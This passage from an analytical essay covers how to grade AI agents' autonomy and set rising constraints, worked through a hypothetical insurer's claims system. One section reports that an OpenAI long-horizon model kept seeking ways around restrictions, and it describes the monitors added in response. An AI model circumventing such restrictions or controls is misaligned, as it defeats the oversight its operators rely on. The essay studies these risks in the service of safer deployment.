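A consultant can influence the choice while the assistant is still making it, whereas an approver sees a finished proposal. The five roles have no separate category for a veto with a time limit, which mattered to the sleeping customer. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, that does distinguish approval from a veto. At its four levels, the system only recommends, acts with approval, acts unless a person stops it, or acts with no human involvement.

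Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system. If the customer's assistant hires a second agent to compare plumbers and approves its choice, the second agent has an approver even though no person has approved anything. Anyone concerned with human autonomy should count only people as users, and should also check who those people are. When a claims handler approves the system's payments, the handler is the user and the customer is a decision subject. A low grade then means that the insurer's employee has plenty of control, but the customer may have none.

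### Ability, permission and use

A system's grade can describe what the system is able to do, what its deployer permits it to do, or what it does in daily use, and these often differ. The insurer's claims system might be able to settle a claim from start to finish, have permission only to recommend a sum, and in practice settle most claims because handlers accept whatever it recommends.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's degree of automation separately from its ability. A developer can require a capable agent to consult its user before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. A bank's standing order, for example, has no intelligence but can pay the rent unsupervised for years.

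*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at ExxonMobil, is the most detailed recent proposal for grading an agent's ability separately from its permission to act. It grades technical ability from C1 to C5 and the "Allowed Autonomy Level" from A1 to A5. At A1, people carry out the task and call on the agent for single steps. At A2 the agent advises, and at A3 it acts under supervision. At A4 people set goals and limits but do not supervise the steps, and at A5 they set only the policies within which the agent runs an operation.

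A reviewer first grades the system's ability, which caps the permitted level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. The reviewer then considers the possible harm, whether people can reverse the agent's actions and who is accountable for them, and chooses a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company redesigns the system. The cap suits agents that reason and plan but works badly for simple software. A standing order would probably rank no higher than C1, yet it safely does far more alone than A1 would permit.

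Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company gives one level less autonomy than they can handle. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do this alone (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision (C3), but it only gives advice (A2) because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

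These cases show that a company can apply the method, but not that the method prevents accidents. The company's own staff assigned the grades, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the framework in more applications to future work.

Of the three, I think permission should set the constraints for everyday operation when a deployer gives a capable system only narrow permissions. If the claims system can only draft a letter for a handler, it cannot underpay anybody by itself. If ability set the constraints, an insurer that used a powerful model only for drafting would face the same requirements as one that let it pay claims, and would have less reason to keep the permissions narrow.

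A limit on what a system may do should count only if something enforces it. An insurer that gives the system its bank password and instructs it not to make payments has not removed its ability to pay, so the system should face the same constraints as one that makes payments. Even rare misbehaviour adds up when agents act often enough. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an automatic monitor to check agents' actions before they happen. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, or over 20,000 decisions that the company's written rules alone would not have stopped.

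Ability still matters because permissions can change quickly. Zheng and colleagues see it as an advantage that a company can move a system between A2 and A3 without grading its ability again. But this also means that an employee could widen a very capable system's permissions in an afternoon. The more a system could do with wider permissions, the harder it should be to widen them. Requiring a user's approval can also add little protection. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that can earn money alone carries similar risks to one that first needs a single click from its user.

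A system's autonomy should be judged by how people actually use it when that differs from what the rules allow. Suppose an insurer's rules describe a system as an adviser, but claims handlers have not changed any of its last 5,000 recommendations. The insurer should treat the system as the decision-maker until someone has looked into why.

### Inspecting code and permissions

The way to measure autonomy with the fewest resources is to examine how developers have set up a system, without running it. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it could take, the environment it ran in, how its agents' interactions were organised, how it involved people, and how easily people could see what it was doing.

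Some of these attributes depend on a single line of code. One AutoGen setting controls whether the agent asks for human input after every step, only when deciding whether to stop, or never. Another determines whether the agent runs in a sealed-off part of the computer. In seven of the ten applications, the agents never consulted the user, and eight of the ten could run arbitrary code.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness, since a regulator probably most wants to know what a system can do to the world. The pilot also covered only ten applications, five of them picked for their significance, so it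 cannot show how common any setting is.

Reading code also doesn't always show which of two systems is more automated. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less automated than one that needs it after every mouse click. The answer depends on what the agent could do between approvals. An insurer that buys its software may not see the code, but it can list the accounts, files and payment limits it has given the system. This takes about an hour and catches the case of the bank password.

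### Testing how much help a task needs

Code does not show whether an agent could finish a task without help. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person stands by and gives as little help as possible:

1. The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at the observer level.
2. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks and gives only approvals and rejections, as an approver would.
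3. If it fails again, the tester adds the help of a consultant, then a collaborator, and so on until it passes.
4. The tester's log of the help shows which level the agent has reached.

Suppose the insurer tests its claims system on 200 old claims with known correct outcomes and sets a pass mark of 95 per cent. Alone, the system gets 88 per cent right. A handler who rejects its worst proposals raises this to 93 per cent. A handler who also answers questions about the policy raises it to 96 per cent, which is above the pass mark, so the system is at the consultant level.

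This test can give the same grade to a weak agent and a strong agent built to wait for approval. Both fail the first round, the weak agent because it gets claims wrong and the strong agent because it is still waiting. Both might pass once an approver is present, although the weak agent needs help and the strong agent needs only permission. The test therefore mixes up the two things that Feng and colleagues want to separate. The tester can distinguish them by recording why each run failed.

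The result also holds only for the version and setting tested. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, and that a new certificate be required if the agent's tools or surroundings change. An insurer should likewise retest its claims system after connecting it to a new database.

### Logging what happens in use

A test cannot show how people treat a system after six months of working with it. For that the insurer needs logs of when people step in. Lassiter and Bent give two formulas:

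Intervention rate = (number of tasks in which a person stepped in) / (number of tasks)

Interventions per step = (number of interventions) / (number of steps the system took)

If handlers intervene once on each of 50 claims out of 1,000, the intervention rate per claim is 5 per cent. If the system takes 20 steps per claim, there are 50 interventions in 20,000 steps, so the rate per step is 0.25 per cent. A supplier could make its product look more independent by quoting the second figure, or by splitting the same work into smaller steps. A low rate may mean that handlers had nothing to correct or that they did not look.

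Anthropic, which sells AI agents, published a large study of agents in use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Its researchers analysed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. The researchers also studied sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using a sample of 500,000 sessions for some questions.

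The median stretch of unattended work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile duration rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that time is a poor measure of automation because a faster model does the same work in less time.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each action in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between a person's messages), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that go wrong more often, as Anthropic notes.

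Of the tool calls made by the customers' agents, 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A Claude model classified the calls, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73 per cent. In a sample of a million calls, even 0.8 per cent is about 8,000.

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more independence than people give them, and advises against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Both conclusions suit a company that earns more when agents do more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make the first claim too, and they have the same interest. Anthropic supports the claim with an estimate that one of its models could succeed half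 the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But it concedes that this figure measures how hard a task is for people and cannot be compared directly with minutes of unattended work.

The advice about approvals is better supported, at least for programming, where users can test the result and usually undo it. It applies poorly to insurance, because the customer with the burst pipe cannot see the claims system and so cannot interrupt it the way a programmer interrupts Claude Code to protect her own project.

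### What a single grade leaves out

Critics object that people can learn little about a system from one number, because it leaves out what is at stake and whether anyone can reverse a mistake. An agent that can only use a calculator might rank at the top of a scale because it runs unattended all day, while an agent that handles payments worth millions ranks lower because it asks before each one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) responds with a profile that grades each agent on four properties: how far it acts without direction, how much it can affect its surroundings, how complex its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can do.

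The grade also depends on what someone counts as part of the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line whose products a person inspects. A manager can describe it as a fully automated line followed by a separate check, or as one system with a person in it. The credit agency SCHUFA relied on a similar division when it argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. To prevent this, the insurer should grade everything from the arrival of a claim to the payment, whichever company supplies each part.

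Manheim and Homewood add that most scales focus on who decides and who acts, and neglect how people come to understand the situation beforehand. A handler may make the final decision about a kitchen she knows only from three photographs that the system selected. The decision is formally hers, but the system has largely determined it by choosing what she sees.

The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues address this last criticism by grading the selection of photographs separately. Evidence from programming suggests that autonomy does differ between functions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden. Here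 too, an AI model did the classifying.

Anthropic also grades its own research task by task, on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no person involved). By August 2026, Raj reports, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, under human supervision (AL4), and did none of it at AL5. The index is based on about 15,000 tasks sorted into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Because Anthropic used its own product to measure that product, an outside check would make the 26 per cent more credible. But grading by task shows which work people still control, which a single grade for the whole company could not.

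Grading each function separately can understate how much a system does on its own. In ExxonMobil's system for repairing data, each component ranked at C3, but together they ranked at C4 because they could find a gap, diagnose its cause and fix it. The insurer should therefore grade each function and then assess what the whole system can do before a person intervenes.

### Grading the claims system

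Suppose the insurer lets its claims system do the following with claims of up to €5,000. The handler's role is one of the five that Feng and colleagues define.

| Function | What the system does | Handler's role | Can the insurer undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Selects the policy clauses, photographs and past claims to consider | Observer | Yes, if someone notices what is missing |
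| Analysing | Estimates the damage and how long the pipe leaked | Observer | Yes, if someone checks the estimate |
| Deciding what to pay | Sets the payment at €1,500 | Observer | Usually, but the customer may have to contest it |
| Deciding whether to allege fraud | Points out unusual features of the claim | Operator | Only in part, because an accusation can damage her reputation |
| Acting | Prepares the transfer once she accepts | Approver | Partly, because the insurer can add money more easily than recover it |

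An employee approves only the transfer, after the system has chosen the evidence, estimated the damage and set the sum. The insurer could still truthfully advertise that an employee approves every payment. But if it graded the whole system on that last step, it would record the employee's approval and miss that nobody had judged the customer's claim.

The fraud row is the reverse, since the system only flags something and a handler investigates and decides. It would be a mistake to grade this work as highly automated just because the same software also sets payments. The system's analysis still deserves attention because the handler may start from its estimate that the pipe leaked for a month.

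The table records permissions, so the insurer should fill it in again from its logs. If the logs show that handlers release transfers in batches of 300 without opening a file, they are observers of that function too. The insurer should also add a row for the customer, who can accept the €1,500, contest it or ask for a person, but has no part in choosing which photographs the system considers.

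## Setting constraints that rise with automation

Grading a system is useful only if someone acts on the grade. The usual proposal is to constrain a system more tightly the more it does without people. A constraint is any limit or requirement that a deployer or legislator places on a system, such as a spending cap, a test it has to pass or a ban on certain actions.

### The principle and its history

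The best-known version of this principle comes from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which the European Commission set up to draft ethics guidelines. In 2019 the group wrote that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over an AI system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Governance covers who answers for the system, which records the deployer keeps and who checks them. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats the principle word for word and describes the guidelines as non-binding.

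AI HLEG's *Draft ethics guidelines*, from December 2018, had instead tied testing and governance to the "degree of autonomy" that people give a system. Suppose an insurer has two systems that set and send payments without asking anyone. One pays immediately, while the other holds each payment for a day so that a handler can review and stop it. A person can oversee only the second system, so it needs less testing under the 2019 wording. That wording also covers a system that looks less automated because a handler must approve every payment, but that she can hardly oversee because she has about a minute to approve each one.

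The 2019 wording is therefore better, although it is harder to apply. An insurer can look up a system's permissions in a list, but it has to watch its handlers work to learn how much they can oversee. The degree of automation gives a convenient first estimate of how much oversight is missing.

In July 2020, after a pilot with more than 350 participants, the group turned its guidelines into a checklist, the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like*, a guide for financial companies by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists some of the questions in the guidelines. They include whether an organisation has more specific controls for a self-learning or autonomous system, and whether its stop button ends a process entirely, ends part of it or hands control to a person. The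 customer with the burst pipe would want the button to hand over control, because her claim would otherwise be stuck.

A related rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures for high-risk systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The expert group instead wanted testing and governance to make up for missing oversight. If a claims system runs all night, the insurer could follow the group's guidelines by testing it more thoroughly, but under the Act's approach, the insurer would also have to ask whether someone should be on duty.

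### Why missing oversight matters

A handler who reads a claim before the insurer pays it can notice that the invoice belongs to another customer. If nobody reads it, the mistake may surface only when a customer complains, which customers rarely do when they are overpaid. While handlers were correcting five claims in every hundred, the insurer also knew roughly how often the system erred. Once they stop checking, its estimate is only as recent as its last test. This is a good reason for more testing in particular, and the 2018 draft hints at it by calling for systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser".

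Automated systems also act faster. A handler who misunderstands a flood clause might get 30 claims wrong before a colleague corrects her, but software could make the same mistake on thousands of claims before the office opens. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) warns that errors can build on one another when an agent takes many steps in a row. A system that misreads the date on a photograph might conclude that a pipe leaked for two months, reject the claim and then cancel the policy.

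Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The insurer can ask a handler why she rejected a claim. When the system rejects it, the software supplier, the team that connected it to the customer files and the manager who set its limits can each blame the others. Adding a person only for appearances can make this worse. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) repeats a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which people near an opaque system take the blame for its failures. Stricter governance can prevent this by naming in advance who answers for the system and giving that person the power to stop it.

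Finally, people may be unable to take over. Handlers who have not judged a claim for two years will be out of practice, and even a skilled team cannot pick up 3,000 half-finished claims at once. The 2018 draft proposes a fall-back plan, in which a system that runs into difficulty switches to simpler rules or prompts a human operator before continuing. The second option helps only if the insurer still employs enough operators.

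### Counting the errors that get through

A simple formula shows how quickly these effects add up:

Expected uncaught loss = *n* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *l*

- *n* is the number of actions the system takes in a day.
- *e* is the share of those actions that are wrong.
- *c* is the share of errors that someone catches before they do harm, so 1 − *c* is the share not caught.
- *l* is the average loss from an error that nobody catches.

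The AI Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The formula separates the probability into parts that the insurer can change.

Suppose the insurer starts with a small system that handlers watch closely and then extends it to far more work with much less checking (all figures are illustrative):

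| | Closely watched | Mostly unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
| Errors that get through in a day | 0.2 | 90 |
| Loss a day, at €500 per error | €100 | €45,000 |

The system is no less accurate than before, but the errors that get through have risen from one every five days to 90 a day, a 450-fold increase. This is because the system takes 100 times as many actions, and the share of errors not caught has risen 4.5 times, from 20 to 90 per cent.

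To bring the daily loss back to €100, the insurer could cut the error rate by a factor of 450, from one in 100 actions to one in 45,000, or cut the average loss per error from €500 to about €1.11. It could also combine the two, for example by cutting the error rate by a factor of 10 and the average loss per error by a factor of 45.

Reducing the harm from each error is usually an easier way to get there than improving accuracy alone, because the insurer would have to prove the improvement. By the 3/*n* rule used for the test calls, showing that the error rate is below one in 45,000 would take 135,000 error-free test actions in a row. If a person takes one minute to check each action, that is 2,250 hours, more than a year's work for one employee, and a major software update would make the result out of date. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 error-free actions, or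 50 hours.

Whether 450 is the right factor depends on what the insurer compares. It is right if the extra actions are new or if the insurer can only afford to lose €100 a day. For a single customer, the risk of an uncaught error in an action affecting her rises by a factor of 4.5, from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. And if people used to carry out the other 9,900 actions with an uncaught error rate of 2 per cent, they let through 198 errors a day, so 90 is an improvement.

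Average losses can also understate the risk of a rare disaster. A faulty update might cause no errors for months and then thousands on the day of a storm, so the insurer should ask how much it could lose on its worst day as well as on a typical one. Some losses do not fit the formula. In an example from the expert group's 2018 draft, a system misreads a medicine claim and wrongly refuses to reimburse it, which money can put right. But if a system discriminates against someone, the draft adds, an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much as money.

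### A ladder for the insurer

The insurer can choose from six kinds of constraint. The table starts with those that interfere least with the system's work and ends with a ban.

| Constraint | What the insurer does | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Lets the system read claims and propose payments, but not change policies or bank details | The kinds of error that are possible |
| Caps | Limits payments to €5,000 per claim and €200,000 a day | The loss per error and the loss on the worst day |
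| Reversibility | Lets customers reopen a settlement for 30 days | The loss per error |
| Testing | Tries the system on old claims before launch and after every update, and checks a sample of live decisions | The error rate, once the insurer fixes what it finds |
| Approval | Has a handler decide before the system's answer takes effect | The share of errors not caught |
| Prohibition | Keeps the system out of the task | The number of actions, to zero |

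Several moderate constraints can together keep losses down to a level that none could achieve alone. Suppose caps reduce the average loss per error from €500 to €50, and a right to reopen settlements reduces it further to €10. Testing and repairs cut the error rate from 1 to 0.2 per cent, and requiring handlers to approve the most doubtful cases cuts the share of errors not caught from 90 to 50 per cent. The 10,000 actions then produce 20 errors a day, of which ten get through at €10 each, so the daily loss is again €100.

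Real measures overlap, so the insurer should not multiply their separate effects. Approval may mostly catch large errors, which the cap already prevents. The cap also sends bigger claims to handlers, so the insurer should count their mistakes too. Ten people a day would still get a wrong result, up from one every five days at the start. Their losses are small, but they need a way to have a person reconsider the decision.

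How many constraints a system needs depends on its task. If it only drafts letters that a handler rewrites, narrow permissions and a basic test may be enough. If it pays claims of up to €5,000, it also needs caps, continued testing and a way to undo mistakes. A handler needs to decide on each rejection before it takes effect, because rejected customers get no money while they contest the decision, and most never contest it. The insurer should prohibit the system from accusing anyone of fraud. When the insurer adds approval, it should keep the other constraints, because a handler who approves payments in batches does not replace a cap.

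The customer can also set constraints for her own assistant, using fewer levels. She might let it book a plumber for up to €500, restrict it to bookings she can cancel, and forbid it to accept a final settlement.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a more formal way to match constraints to systems. A reviewer scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including automation, the actions it may take, how many people an error could affect and whether anyone can reverse the error. An agent goes in the strictest of three tiers if it scores a 3 on any dimension or if people can only observe it. Agents in the lowest tier need safeguards such as documentation and activity logs. In the middle tier, the deployer adds limits on behaviour, closer monitoring and a way to shut the agent down. In the strictest tier, the deployer also has outsiders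 validate the agent.

The rule keeps an average from hiding a serious danger. An agent that scores 1 on eleven dimensions and 3 on reversibility averages only about 1.2, but it still goes into the top tier. The average never decides the tier under these rules, since an agent that scores 1 on everything averages 1, and any higher score already moves it up. This makes the method too strict. Long-term memory also scores 3, so a harmless assistant that remembers a customer's preferred language would be in the same tier as one that can empty her bank account. An insurer could keep the single-score rule for reversibility, the scale of harm and the power to make payments, and treat the other dimensions less strictly.

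Liu and colleagues also want deployers to reassess an agent whenever its abilities, tools or setting change. The insurer should decide in advance when it will tighten a constraint. For instance, it could halve the payment cap if a weekly sample of 200 payments contains more than four errors, and restore it only after someone has found the cause. If the insurer waits until errors appear to decide, the manager whose targets depend on the system will have a reason to explain them away.

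### How OpenAI restored a paused model

OpenAI recently tightened constraints on a model and then partly relaxed them. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model's persistence helped it with hard problems, but it also kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI paused access after seeing this behavior, which its existing tests had not revealed.

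The difficulty arose partly because the company's controls applied to each action separately. Actions that each seem acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The insurer could have the same problem if its system sent 40 payments of €4,900 to one plumber. Each payment would be below the €5,000 cap, but together they would total €196,000.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to keep following instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. It gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done. OpenAI then recreated a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards in place. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that it judged all the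 missed ones to be low-severity. The company then restored limited internal access, and on 20 July 2026 it wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

In the formula's terms, the training was meant to reduce errors, the monitoring to catch more of them, and the limited access to keep down the number of actions and the possible loss. The evidence that this worked is encouraging but thin. OpenAI assessed its own model, gave no catch rate, and acknowledged that the recreated runs did not always go the same way as the originals. Several weeks is also a short time to look for rare failures. The case is stronger evidence for starting with limited access. The company could pause the model and learn from its behaviour because few people were using it and someone was watching. An insurer that launches a system for all its customers at once has no such opportunity.

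### Whether to ban full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish five levels of AI agent and think that no set of safeguards is enough for the highest. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set, and they argue that nobody should develop one.

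They gathered claims about AI agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and compared benefits and risks for 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety. More automation can bring both benefits and risks for some values, including efficiency, but they found that the risks grow for privacy, safety and security. Their security argument explains why they draw the line at agents that write new code. At lower levels of automation, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes new code may create security breaches that its developers did not foresee.

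The insurer should never let a system change its own permissions, payment caps or logs, however well it performs. Caps and permissions reduce the expected loss only while they stay in force. If a system can rewrite them, the insurer no longer knows the largest possible loss, and can't learn it by testing the system under the old limits.

How much harm an agent can do depends on what it can access, as well as on whether it can write code. An agent that writes and runs programs on a sealed computer with no valuable data can do little harm. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it, which would not require writing any code. They weigh possible benefits and harms by reasoning from other people's accounts and do not measure how often the harms occur, so their finding that full autonomy has no clear benefit is a judgement that later evidence could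 change. Supporters of more general AI hope it will help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over it even if it does.

They close with a false alarm, which they date to 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the mistake. The story supports human oversight, but it also shows how dangerous a system can be when it takes no action itself, since the computers had only issued a warning.

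### Whether automation threatens autonomy

In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, Prunkl argues that people do not necessarily lose autonomy when machines do more without them. In her example, Sarah is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what he likes. John decides what to buy, but Sarah keeps her autonomy because she asked him voluntarily and knew what she was asking. Prunkl argues that people can hand tasks to an AI system in the same way without losing autonomy.

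Prunkl argues that even if Sarah had no time to shop and had to ask, this dependence alone could not destroy her autonomy, because everyone depends on other people and on technologies such as electricity. Prunkl asks instead whether a dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. She accepts that automated loan decisions can limit people's lives and that recommendation algorithms can manipulate people, but she attributes these harms to how people use the systems, the context and the unpredictability of some AI, rather than to automation itself.

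She is right that the insurance customer would be no freer if a handler, rather than software, had refused her claim under the same unfair rule. But the principle of rising constraints needs only the assumption that errors do more damage when nobody can notice them, which is weaker than assuming a trade-off between two kinds of autonomy. John's shopping, for example, would need more checks if he bought food for 10,000 households and nobody saw the bags until they were empty.

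Prunkl's argument does show a limit to what constraints can achieve. Even if the insurer tested its claims system thoroughly, capped its payments and made a manager accountable for it, the customer would still have had no say in whether the system judged her claim. Fewer errors would make the system safer for her, but only a choice, such as an opt-out, would make her relationship to it more like Sarah's to John.

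### Scaling by use or by capability

The AI Act mainly sorts systems by what people use them for. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas with high-risk systems. The degree of automation matters mostly afterwards, when a provider works out how much oversight a high-risk system needs. Putting the stakes first is sensible, but a list of uses will have gaps. The Act's list, for example, omits water damage claims.

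Kandikatla and Radeljić also begin with risk and use it to choose the form of oversight. For low-risk uses, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial, they would have people monitor the system and step in when it flags a problem. For medium- and high-risk uses, such as selecting patients for the trial, a person would take part in the decision. People should keep final authority in sensitive matters even when the AI runs by itself.

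Their method works in the opposite direction from the expert group's principle, which starts from a shortage of oversight and is used to decide what should make up for it. A deployer can use both. The insurer might conclude from the stakes that a handler should decide every rejection, and then find after a flood that it has too few handlers. It would then need the principle to decide whether tighter caps and more testing could make up for the shortage or whether the rejections must wait.

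The safety frameworks of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead base safeguards on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. This suits models whose uses the developer cannot predict. A chatbot that only answers questions has a low degree of automation, but it could do enormous harm by giving dangerous information to someone who would misuse it. This basis is much less useful for the insurer, because a claims system can underpay thousands of people without having any dangerous knowledge.

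### Where the principle misleads

The expert group's principle holds only when all other things are equal, and they rarely are. Suppose software sorts the insurer's incoming photographs into folders all night, unsupervised. It takes 50,000 actions a day and gets 2 per cent wrong, which puts 1,000 photographs in the wrong folder. If handlers need five seconds to move each one, correcting the errors takes less than an hour and a half. Stricter governance would cost the insurer more than the errors do. The Commission's example of a minor error is an application suggesting an unsuitable book, which it contrasts with one misdiagnosing a cancer.

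Medical software can be dangerous even if it only gives advice. Suppose a hospital uses it on 20 scans a day, it wrongly clears 1 per cent of them, and doctors catch 80 per cent of those errors (again illustrative). Only 0.04 errors a day get through, a fifth as many as from the insurer's closely watched system. But that is about 15 patients a year whose disease goes untreated, and the lost months can't be recovered. A hospital that set constraints by the degree of automation would treat this software leniently because a doctor always decides. The formula is a better guide because it accounts for the large loss per error, which justifies thorough testing despite the doctor's involvement.

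The principle can also lead a deployer to add people where they make things worse, as in Lobel's example of aircraft that may fly close together only on autopilot. The same can happen with claims. Suppose a system decides 1 per cent of claims wrongly. Handlers review its decisions and correct half of those errors, but they also change 2 per cent of the correct decisions to wrong ones. The uncorrected errors come to 0.5 per cent of all claims and the new ones to almost 2 per cent, so the total error rate rises from 1 to about 2.5 per cent. The formula for uncaught loss doesn't show this increase because it accounts for the errors that people catch but not those they introduce.

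Checking can also cause harm through delay. Kandikatla and Radeljić recognise that waiting for an expert may hold up urgent decisions, such as in a medical emergency. If a flood has driven hundreds of customers from their homes, automatically paying them €500 each straight away, with a few mistakes, may help them more than paying accurately three weeks later.

The insurer should therefore try an approval step before making it compulsory. It can have handlers review a random half of the system's decisions on old claims with known outcomes, then compare the final error rates and waiting times of the two halves. If approval makes the results worse, the insurer should rely on caps, reversibility and testing instead. It should then keep its handlers for customers who ask for a person and for the kinds of claim they handle better than the system does.

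## Making human control effective

A handler who approves an AI system's decisions protects customers only if she can recognise and stop a wrong one. Experiments with doctors and pilots show that people in this position often let errors through, including some they would probably have caught without the machine.

### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, though laws and company policies often use the two words interchangeably. Control works before or during a system's operation and prevents failures. Oversight finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. It can prevent harm only by triggering a control. A handler who watches a system send payments is overseeing it, and she also controls it if she can hold a payment back.

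The insurer needs both (the figures are illustrative):

| | Control | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The insurer caps payments at €5,000 | Testers try to make the system pay false claims |
| During operation | A handler stops a payment before it leaves | An alarm alerts a handler when rejections double in a day |
| Afterwards | None, because the payment has gone | An auditor checks old decisions, and customers can ask for human review |

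The right mix depends on how fast the system works and how well the insurer can define in advance what the system may do. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits beforehand. A payment cap works the same way. But the insurer cannot list every innocent explanation for a stain under a sink, so it needs a person to judge such cases.

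That judgement can have more or less influence on the outcome. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish three arrangements, using the example of a route planner. The driver can only accept or reject one route, can choose between several, or can help plan the journey from the start. In the first arrangement, a handler could release or block a payment of €1,500 but could not raise it to €3,700. Her veto would still be useful, because people can sometimes see that an answer is wrong even when they can't work out the right one. More involvement would help her understand how the system reached its figure. But Chiodo and colleagues point out that it also makes responsibility harder to assign, because the result comes from a long exchange between person and machine.

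### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical account of real control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Some proposals required only that a person be "in the loop", a requirement that an operator could meet by pressing a button whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that this operator controls very little, and propose two conditions for real control, called tracking and tracing.

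Tracking requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or the relevant facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

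The insurer's system made the same kind of mistake when it rejected the burst-pipe claim because of a stain from an older leak, since the policy excludes slow leaks, not stains. To test for tracking, the insurer could give the system old files in which a stain has an innocent explanation, such as an invoice for an earlier repair, and others in which a pipe leaked for two months without leaving a stain. If the decisions depend on the stain rather than the length of the leak, the system fails the condition, however accurate it is on ordinary claims.

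Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons the system must track. The reasons may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, and they may be bad. An insurer that deliberately tuned its system to underpay could therefore have meaningful control over it. The customer also needs rules about which reasons an insurer may act on.

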